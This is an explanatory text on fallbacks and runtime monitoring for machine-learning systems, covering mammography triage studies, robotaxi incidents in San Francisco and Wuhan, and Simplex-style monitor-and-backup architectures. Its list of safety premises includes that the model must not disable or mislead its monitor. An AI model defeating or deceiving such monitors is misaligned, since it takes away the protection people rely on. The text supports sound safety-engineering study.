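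Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a prediction, so they may have looked less carefully after seeing the tag. Based on the study's figures, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations in the software group and 2.3 in the control group. Over-trust, chance or the radiologists' choice of examinations could explain the difference. The radiologists sent about 5% of normal-tagged examinations to a conference in both groups, so they did not simply accept the tag.

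The Swedish MASAI trial provides better evidence on missed cancers, because it assigned women at random and counted interval cancers. Its software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 women. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the trial's limit was 20% more. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms.

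Researchers in Spain went further and left low-risk examinations unread. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on their study of 31,301 women. The table compares the three studies, with MASAI's detection, recall and workload figures from Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Study | Who reads low-risk examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without software | Women recalled, with and without software | Reading workload |
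|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% | Not directly compared |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 44% lower |
| Spanish study | Nobody | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% | 64% lower |

The handover alone may not explain the higher detection, because in all three studies the software also helped radiologists with the examinations they read. In Norway, a retrospective study of 30,724 examinations tested the effect of sending only high-risk ones to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found (Yao and Chae, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2026). A larger test of AI-assisted screening began in England in November 2026 and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's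 largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### How a handover can mislead

Researchers often evaluate rejectors by combining a model's stored predictions with decisions that people made on their own. This assumes that people who are told the model has abstained decide as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

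Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers used the true diagnoses to replace every wrong prediction, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

For conditions the model got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Withholding that prediction restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who were told that the model had abstained left more conditions untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

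Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. They had all ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so explaining this in advance did not prevent the effect. Fatigue may have contributed, since the cases without AI always came first.

The experiment also used an unusually good rejector. About 89% of the predictions it withheld were wrong, compared with 27% for the photograph classifier described earlier at its strictest setting. A real rejector would therefore withhold many more predictions that could have helped.

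The result is also a problem for learning to defer if the training records come from experts who worked alone. In the example with four kinds of scan, the B scans should stay with the model if the handover lowers the radiologist's accuracy on them from 90% to below 70%.

People can also put too much trust in the predictions they do receive. Sánchez's review describes experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and one trial in which AI literacy training did not prevent this. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single studies or weak designs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

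### Workload and delay

Selective risk does not measure the work that rejections create. Suppose a screening service photographs 300 patients a day and has one specialist who can review 40 rejected cases. If the software rejects 4% of patients, 12 cases arrive each day and the specialist can review them all. If it rejects 24%, 72 cases arrive and the backlog grows by 32 a day. After 20 working days, 640 patients are waiting, which is 16 days of work for the specialist. The accuracy of the accepted predictions may be the same at both rejection rates.

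The number of cases a system hands to staff can change after installation if live data differ from earlier data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, and the live data differed enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold. Frequent requests lead to what *Planning for Mistakes* calls notification fatigue, in which people start to dismiss prompts without reading them.

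The number of cases is only a rough measure of the work. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Skipping those tagged normal would have removed 59% of the examinations but only about 46% of the reading time, and the remaining examinations would have been harder on average.

Some of the work moves to later stages of screening. For every 1,000 women, the Spanish study found one extra cancer but recalled about seven more women, and each recall means further tests and an anxious wait. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the software could trigger an additional review after the radiologists had decided against a recall. Two or three senior readers carried out each review, so the extra work fell on the most experienced staff.

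Routine use of AI may also weaken the skills that a handover depends on. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After AI assistance became routine, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the decline. If the decline is real, a rejector trained on old records will overestimate the doctors' accuracy and hand them cases that the model would now handle better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* addresses changes in an expert's accuracy over time.

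## Fail-safe states and fallbacks

When nobody can take over a rejected case in time, the system has to continue without the prediction or stop. Designers choose this response in advance, often without knowing every situation where the system will need it. In several robotaxi incidents since 2023, a response built in as a precaution caused much of the trouble.

### Safe states

When a component fails, a fail-safe system moves to a safe state, where the risk is acceptable without the model, and usually stops performing its function. A fail-operational system continues to perform its function after the failure, at least until it can reach a safe state. A system that degrades gracefully performs only part of its function or performs the whole function less well.

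A driverless train that brakes and waits when its obstacle detector fails is fail-safe. An aircraft must be fail-operational until it lands. If its vision-based landing system withholds the runway's position, the aircraft needs another source of guidance, or enough control to climb away and try again. A news site harms nobody when its recommendation model fails, but it cannot leave its front page empty, so it can degrade gracefully by showing every reader the most popular stories.

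*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) applies the term "graceful degradation" to models as well as systems. A system degrades gracefully if it loses as little performance as possible when parts of it stop working. A model does so if it loses as little performance as possible on inputs far from its training data, for example by giving a coarser answer. A disaster-response drone might report that land is flooded without identifying what lies under the water. A system can degrade gracefully even if its model does not, as when a car slows down in fog but its sign classifier fails completely.

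Only a whole system in its surroundings can have a safe state. According to *Safety*, neither software nor a model can be unsafe by itself, because harm arises when software acts on the world or people act on its output. A classifier that returns "no prediction" is in the same state whether the car is parked or doing 120 km/h on a motorway, but the risk is different. A train that stops in a tunnel with a fire on board may still be in danger. Designers who specify stopping as the response to a failure therefore also need to consider where the system might stop.

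### Fallbacks from simple to complex

The table orders the common fallbacks by how much engineers have to build, using the car that reads speed-limit signs.

| Fallback | What the car does without a reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tells the driver | Somebody has to be available and able to respond |
| Discard | Ignores the sign | The rest of the system must work without the reading |
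| Default output | Assumes a preset limit, such as 50 km/h | The preset value may not suit the situation |
| Last good value | Keeps the previous limit | The value goes out of date |
| Simpler model | Runs a smaller classifier | The smaller classifier makes more mistakes |
| Model without the broken inputs | Estimates the limit from map data when the camera fails | Engineers need a model for each kind of loss they want to cover |
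| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Slows down and stops, or pulls over | The car needs working controls and a suitable place to stop |

The architects whom Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed described alerts, discarded results and default outputs, though only one of them had used a default output. The researchers describe these options as cheap and more predictable than a model, but crude, and see them mostly as a last resort. Alerts to ordinary users work only if the users know that they are dealing with a model, since otherwise they may not recognise or report the problem.

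A second model can give better answers, but developers have to build and maintain several models, and the system needs more computing power. The researchers recommend a second model for systems that need high dependability and for which a simple fallback is too crude. They also conclude that nearly every system should have some kind of fallback.

A default output can be dangerous if nobody checks it against the surroundings. A limit of 50 km/h is cautious in a town, but a car that suddenly slows to 50 on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. A default can also hide the failure. The news site's front page looks normal when it shows popular stories, so the model might not be working for a week before anybody notices. An alert to the developers solves this with little effort.

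Reusing the last good value suits quantities that change slowly. A speed limit usually holds until the next sign, although a car at 20 m/s covers 1.2 kilometres in a minute and may pass that sign without detecting it. The distance to the car in front can change much faster. If the last good value was 30 metres and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the stored value is wrong by 15 metres after three seconds. Engineers need to set an expiry time for each stored value, after which the system uses another fallback.

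A minimal-risk manoeuvre ends in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The standard definition is in SAE J3016, a recommended practice that sets out the terms and levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this definition is weaker than the name suggests. It requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available.

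### Several fallbacks in one payment system

*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* describes how the payment company Trustly combines several of these fallbacks. Its main model uses data from the payer's bank to estimate the risk that a payment is fraudulent. Trustly needs this estimate quickly, but the bank's data may be missing or corrupted, and the model may be slow or unavailable.

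If the bank fails to supply a group of data, the system uses a model trained without that group. If the model service does not respond, the system may call it again, depending on the payment, the time left and the chance that the next call will also fail. If the system cannot reach any model on the service, a small model inside the main payment software estimates the risk. This model uses less data and little memory, and works as long as the payment software is running.

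A system may need many fallback models to cover every possible loss of data. With three groups of data, A, B and C, it would need six, one for each pair (AB, AC and BC) and one for each single group. *N* groups require 2ᴺ − 2 fallback models. The paper gives the number as *N*!, which is also six for three groups but is wrong for larger numbers. Five groups require 30 models, not 120. Even 30 is a lot to maintain, so the paper recommends measuring the candidates' performance and keeping only a few. If the model that uses only C performs as well as the one that uses B and C, the first can replace the second.

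Repeated calls use up the time available. In the paper's example, the system must respond within 300 milliseconds. If it waits 100 milliseconds for each call, three failed calls leave no time for a fallback. It could make two calls and keep the last 100 milliseconds for a fallback model. It could also run the fallback model alongside the main one, so that a second answer is ready if the first fails to arrive. This doubles some of the computing work, so the paper suggests doing it selectively, for example for large payments, where a missed fraud costs more.

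The main argument for separate fallback models is that engineers can measure their accuracy before anything fails, whereas a model that still expects the missing data may behave unpredictably. But engineers measure that accuracy under ordinary conditions, and fraudsters who learn of a bank's outage may send more payments through that bank while it lasts. The fallback model would then face a harder mix of cases than the one used to test it.

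Trustly measured the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most frauds and raises few false alarms. The worst of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9% below the main model, and the small built-in model about 58% below. Fewer than one payment in ten million reaches the built-in model, so its weakness matters little in normal operation but would matter much more if an outage sent every payment to it.

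These figures show how much accuracy the fallbacks lose, but not how much fraud or downtime the design prevents, because the paper does not compare it with a simpler system. The design also responds mainly to easily recognised failures, such as missing data or a late answer, and not to a score that arrives on time but is wrong.

### The time budget

A fallback must finish before the harm occurs. The time available, which safety engineers call the process safety time, has to be long enough to detect the fault, decide to use the fallback, and complete the physical response.

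For a car that has to stop, the calculation is short. At speed *v*, with a detection time *t* and a steady deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 10 metres in the half second it takes to detect a fault. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 40 metres, so the car needs 50 metres to stop. If an obstacle is only 45 metres away when the fault occurs, the car hits it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h), even though the monitor, the fallback and the brakes all worked as designed.

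| Situation | Detection | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, dry road | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| The same, but detection takes a full second | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |
| The same as the first row, but the road is slippery and braking is half as strong | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |
| 10 m/s, dry road, half a second to detect | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |

A monitor that compares several images before it raises an alarm may give fewer false alarms, but if this takes an extra half-second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs another 10 metres to stop. Halving the speed saves far more distance, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. A car that slows down as soon as visibility gets worse therefore has more time for every later fallback, including a handover to a person.

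Checking this budget requires knowledge of both the software and the physical system. *SafeDSE*, the 2026 tool with the catalogue of nine patterns, also generates safety arguments, which break down a safety claim into smaller claims and the evidence for each. Every claim that is not broken down further must either cite a check that the design has passed or be labelled "undeveloped" with a reason. In the generated arguments, 49% to 62% of these claims cited checks.

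The claim that each detected fault leads to the safe state within the process safety time remains undeveloped. *SafeDSE* can verify how often the processors complete a cycle, and in its patterns a checker returns its verdict within one cycle. But the tool has no information about how far away an obstacle is or how quickly a vehicle brakes, so a vehicle whose design passes all the tool's checks can still stop too late. Engineers have to supply the missing part of the argument for each application.

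### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from an engineering consultancy. Parts of the consultancy's report are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

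The pedestrian entered the car's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Immediate braking would have avoided any contact. The software sent the command to brake and steer about half a second later, when the car had covered roughly two-thirds of that distance. The car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath.

About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved again to pull over as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

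Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the American vehicle safety regulator, explains how the software chose between keeping the car where it was after a collision and pulling it out of traffic. The choice depended on features such as the location and severity of the impact. In the reported collision, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. Either response could be right for some collisions. Pulling over may be safer after a light side impact on a fast road, for example, because a car that stays in its lane may be hit from behind.

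The choice between them depended on the same perception system that had just failed. The software had lost track of the pedestrian shortly before the impact, and the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the manoeuvre, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

Two cruder responses worked better. Before the impact, the software no longer recognised a pedestrian, but it detected an object in the lane and braked in case it was a person. During the manoeuvre, the trapped pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, which triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

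Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every nearby person is clear, and that it should wait briefly for remote assistance. The remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the manoeuvre was already under way. Waiting would have briefly held up traffic, and Koopman suggests that the designers may have been under pressure to avoid this after earlier incidents in which Cruise cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism.

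Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal the problem, so designers have to work through what each fallback would do in unusual circumstances.

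### The San Francisco power cut

The opposite choice, stopping and staying put, caused problems in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request to a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

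SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

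A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three instances is a small number compared with 1,500, but a 40-minute delay can be fatal for someone who needs an ambulance.

The confirmation request is a reject option with a human fallback, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. It failed here because one event caused many cars to send requests at the same time. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and its operators can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request every five hours, and the operators can handle the resulting 200 requests an hour. In a power cut, each moving car sends one request an hour. The queue then grows until about 700 cars are standing still and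 the 300 still moving send only as many requests as the operators can answer. Waymo has not disclosed its real ratio of operators to cars, and its representatives declined to provide it when city supervisors asked.

Waymo's hotline for first responders also became overloaded. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and at least once emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A plan that relies on people to move stranded cars needs enough staff for a day when many cars are stranded, when the city's own crews are likely to be busy.

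Commentators disagree about what was at fault. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith also faults the industry's definition of a safe stop. Smith has argued for years that a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit, so that not every stop qualifies.

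The definition of a minimal risk condition affects how a car is classified. Under SAE J3016, a level 4 system must reach that condition without human help, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. According to Smith, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for assistance, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. The power cut showed that the risk of a stop also depends on how many other cars stop at the same time. Other drivers can usually pass one stationary robotaxi, but several at one junction can block the road and each other.

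Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in groups. It also began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it removes a check that the company had introduced out of caution, so the cars will have to assess more of these junctions correctly by themselves.

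### Wuhan and San Diego in 2026

A similar failure occurred in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in live traffic. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu reports at least 100 stopped vehicles. A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that about 80 to 100 stopped on major roads, including two ring roads. Several other vehicles could not avoid them in time, causing rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

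The column attributes the event to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud service, which made the cars stop on the spot as a minimal-risk strategy. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The police preliminarily found a system failure and reported no injuries. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

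If the column is right, the Wuhan cars had an even weaker fallback than those in San Francisco. A remote operator cannot guide a car that has lost its connection, and every car on the same service may lose its connection at once. The car must therefore be able to leave the traffic lane using only its own sensors and software. That manoeuvre carries the risk seen in the Cruise crash, so the car also needs a reliable check for people around and under it.

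Passengers depended on the same remote staff. FintecDaily relays the account of one passenger who saw an on-screen message that help would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed an emergency button, reached an agent and was able to open the door and walk away. On an elevated ring road with moving traffic, leaving the car might be more dangerous than staying in it.

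*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the incident and had restored them by July. In August, Apollo Go cars returned to outlying parts of Wuhan, away from the busiest roads. This restriction reduces the harm a stopped car can do, even if the cars still respond to a failure by stopping.

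In some places, any stop is dangerous. *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, from The Machine Record, describes a car that stopped on tram tracks on 17 November 2026 as the crossing gates closed, then reversed off them through the lowered barrier. The barrier was damaged, but no collision with a tram was reported. A car should normally never break a barrier, but here it was much safer than staying still. A fallback that treats every traffic rule as absolute would have kept the car on the tracks.

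### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives little detail on which fallback a system must have. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not make such plans compulsory. Article 14 is more concrete, requiring that, where appropriate, the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

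As adopted, the act applies these duties from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Most of the act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own approval rules, but the EU must take the act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

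The existing rules for automated driving are more specific. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre and stops. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds, so the system has to be fail-operational for that long. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once.

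A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires them to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves when they cannot continue. Like SAE J3016, the regulation describes this condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so Smith's objection also applies to it.

Newer rules address some of the problems seen in San Francisco and Wuhan. California's AB 1777 covers how driverless cars and their operators deal with emergency crews, including geofences, areas around an emergency that the cars must stay out of. In China, a compulsory national standard for automated driving reached the approval-draft stage on 16 June 2026. According to 凤凰网, the draft requires a car to respond sensibly using its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

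## Output monitors and switching to a trusted function

An output monitor can also trigger a fallback. It checks a model's output before the rest of the system acts on it. For example, a monitor with a map of speed limits can catch an error that input checks and rejectors miss, such as a model confidently misreading a sharp image of a 60 sign.

A rejector estimates whether a prediction is right, whereas an output monitor checks whether the system can safely act on it. These checks can give different results. Reading the 60 sign as "50" is a mistake, but on most roads the car can safely act on it. Turning the wheels sharply at 120 km/h is unsafe even if the model assigns very high confidence to that command.

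### Limits on outputs

The simplest output monitor is a hard limit, such as the caps on speed and steering angle in the electric vehicle mentioned earlier. The architects whom Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed found hard limits more useful on outputs than on inputs. Executives might refuse to approve an automatic pricing model without upper and lower bounds, and a booking system should never put two passengers in the same seat. Such rules are easy to write because people can recognise an absurd price without knowing the right one.

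For the same reason, a limit lets through every wrong output that is not absurd. Tighter limits would stop more of these outputs, but the architects advised against adding many limits, as they did for inputs. A heavily limited model may return only the answers its developers expected.

Some failures are visible only across many outputs. If a system that used to approve half of all loan applications suddenly approves all of them, each approval may look acceptable by itself. The architects often mentioned tracking the distribution of outputs for this reason. Like a distribution observer on the inputs, this tracking cannot stop an individual bad decision.

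### The safety envelope

A fixed cap does not adjust to the surroundings. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe a more flexible pattern, the safety envelope. A conventionally programmed component is responsible for meeting the whole safety requirement, and the model only improves the system's behaviour within the bounds this component sets.

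The pattern works only if engineers can replace the safety requirement with a stricter one that they can specify completely, even though they cannot specify the task. For example, nobody can completely define a pedestrian. But if a car needs to recognise pedestrians only to avoid hitting them, engineers can require it to avoid all objects instead, and they can program a detector for objects in general. If the learned classifier fails to recognise a pedestrian, the car still treats the person as an obstacle.

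The stricter requirement makes the car more cautious, so it may also brake for an empty cardboard box. Some tasks have no useful stricter requirement. For example, a car could avoid speeding without reading signs by always driving at the lowest limit in the country, but it would be a hazard on a motorway.

Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how much of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, applies to machine learning. Without a specification, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods are unusable, weighted by how strongly it recommends them. If engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the implementation, as with a neural network, about three-quarters of the verification methods are unusable. The programmed component in a safety envelope has both a specification and readable code, so all the methods apply to it.

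In another of their patterns, a cautious rule replaces the classifier only when the classifier is unsure. If a pedestrian detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car applies the rule that any object less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is a pedestrian. The car would then treat a litter bin as a pedestrian, but not a lorry. Like a rejector, this pattern relies on the confidence score, so the rule never runs when the detector is confidently wrong.

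### Building up the aviation patterns

Civil aviation grades the required rigour of development from level A, for the most critical functions, to level E. Fenn and colleagues examine how aircraft designers could combine a model with trusted components. They start with the single channel, in which one component does the whole job, such as a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, and must meet every safety requirement by itself. There is no generally accepted way to determine a model's failure rate or to demonstrate high assurance for it, so they consider this design acceptable only where the safety requirements are minimal.

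The active-monitor design adds a component that disconnects the model's output or marks it as invalid. This protects against wrong outputs by turning them into missing ones, so it suits functions the aircraft can do without for a while. If the function as a whole needs level A, designers typically develop the monitor to level A and the more complex function to level C.

The backup design protects against lost outputs. The main function has to detect its own failure, shut itself off and alert a backup. In conventional designs, the main function can be at level A and the backup at level C. When the main function is learned, Fenn and colleagues suggest putting it at level C and the backup at level A. But a model that returns a wrong answer with high confidence does not detect a failure, so it never alerts the backup.

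Combining the two designs solves this problem, because the monitor decides when the backup takes over. The monitor can look in several places, each with its own difficulty:

- To judge the output from the model's inputs, it needs to know how the right output depends on them.
- If it sees only the output, it needs a definition of a safe output that holds whatever the inputs were.
- With its own sensors, it can check for conditions in which the model performs badly, such as low light, but engineers have to know what those conditions are.

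Engineers learn about those conditions by testing the model, and they may test it only as rigorously as level C requires. A level A monitor would then rely on level C evidence.

Runtime assurance is the general form of combining monitors with a switch to a trusted function. Trusted monitors receive trusted data and may check the model's inputs, outputs and execution. When they detect a danger, the switch transfers control to a trusted function, of which there may be several.

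| Pattern | Failure it covers | Levels if the whole function needs level A |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | None | Model: A |
| Active monitor | Wrong output | Monitor: A; model: C |
| Backup | Lost output, if the model reports it | Backup: A; model: C |
| Monitor and backup | Wrong or lost output | Monitor and backup: A; model: C |
| Runtime assurance | Wrong or lost output, and other signs of danger | Monitors, switch and trusted functions: A; model: C or higher |

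Level C is still demanding for a neural network. Designers who have already used an aircraft-level monitor to reduce a requirement from A to C cannot use a second monitor inside the system to reduce it further. Current rules also require the monitor to detect every failure of the model in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that designers can meet either this requirement or level C with machine learning.

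The model can have a lower level only if a trusted function can take over in any situation. One collision-avoidance design for drones uses neural networks for most situations and a conventional lookup table where the networks perform badly. Nothing overrides the networks in the situations they handle, so they need the same level as the whole function. The design's main benefit is that the networks take up much less memory than a complete table.

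### From Simplex to current standards

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed for control systems in 1998. One early purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on critical equipment. Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001 and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts as a high-performance controller that need not come with any guarantees, a high-assurance controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them.

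Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term "run time assurance" for this approach to a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Researchers later adapted Simplex to neural networks and groups of machines. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a Neural Simplex Architecture, whose high-performance controller is a neural network, and a distributed version, in which each machine has its own safety mechanism.

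The current aviation standard is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It replaced a 2017 edition and is still in ASTM's 2026 volume of aircraft standards, according to a contents list from the Japanese Standards Association. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones, but parts may also apply to crewed aircraft. One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

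The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the trusted components use them. It also sets requirements for coverage, which here means the range of conditions that the safety components protect, not the share of inputs that get a prediction. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe at every point where the model will operate. If a drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 30 metres to open, the designers must add another for lower altitudes or keep the model from flying the drone there.

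The safety components need the full assurance level that the function's role requires. The model can be "unassured", so manufacturers can use off-the-shelf software and update it more easily after certification. This seems more permissive than the process Fenn and colleagues describe, in which a model inside a level A design still needs level C. If regulators insist on level C, manufacturers lose much of this benefit.

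For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers the use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. According to the certification company Nemko, this technical report contains guidance rather than mandatory requirements. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered the first part of a successor, TS 22440. The first part will set requirements and the second will give guidance.

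### The premises of the safety argument

If runtime assurance works as intended, the system stays safe whatever the model does. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The monitor detects every dangerous failure early enough.
2. The model cannot disable or mislead the monitor.
3. The backup can keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over.
4. Switching does not itself create a danger.

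*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* gives a detailed example of how engineers can try to satisfy them. A neural network balances a pole upright on a rotating arm, and a simple conventional controller serves as the backup. The system's state consists of the angles of the pole and the arm and how fast each is changing. The monitor uses these four numbers to compute an index that is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the region of states from which the backup can certainly recover.

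With only the pole's lean and speed, the index might be

index = (lean / 10°)² + (speed / 50° per second)²

If the pole leans by 6° and is falling at 30° per second, the index is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, and the network stays in control. At 45° per second, the index is 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17, so the monitor switches to the backup. The switch does not depend on why the pole is falling this fast or whether the network made a mistake.

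The region from which the backup can recover is only an estimate. The developers sampled its boundary in simulation, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and found no point from which the backup failed to recover. They acknowledge that sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

The monitor also has to act in time. It checks the state every 4 milliseconds, and in principle a bad command could push the pole beyond recovery between two checks. To rule this out, the monitor should check the predicted next state instead of the current one. The developers left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their tests. Leaving out the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum but would leave a gap in the safety argument for an aircraft.

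*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stronger method, real-time reachability, which analyses the system's possible future behaviour within the available computing time. However, the calculation may take too long for systems with many variables.

The network and the safety components share a chip, but a small supervisory program called a hypervisor keeps them in separate virtual machines with their own memory. Only the safety components control the motors. If the network crashes or an attacker takes over its virtual machine, the monitor keeps running.

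Isolation also protects against late answers, because the safety side can switch to the backup if the network misses its deadline. In 10,000 measured cycles, the slowest took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available, almost all of it spent running the network and exchanging data with it. The monitor's calculation took less than 0.001 milliseconds.

Running the model and the monitor in separate virtual machines does not help if both depend on the same faulty data. Fenn and colleagues warn against giving the monitor inputs that the model's software has already processed. That software would then need to meet the monitor's assurance level too.

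**An adequate backup.** The backup has to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to perform as well as the model. On the pendulum, the backup is adequate by design, because the index measures what it can recover from. In an aircraft, how good the backup must be depends on how often and for how long it will be in control. A function that can hold a course for a minute may not be good enough to complete a flight.

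If the monitor returned control as soon as the index fell below 1, the two controllers could alternate rapidly (called chattering) and make the system unstable. The pendulum's monitor therefore returns control only when the index falls below 0.1, for example when the pole leans by 2° and moves at 10° per second.

In a test on the real pendulum, the researchers pushed it hard. The network drove it towards instability, the backup restored its balance, and the network then resumed control. They also built a rover that drives along a corridor at up to about 3 metres per second. As it approaches an obstacle, the safety side limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stops it until a human operator allows it to continue. The limits prevented collisions even when the rover received commands to drive at full speed.

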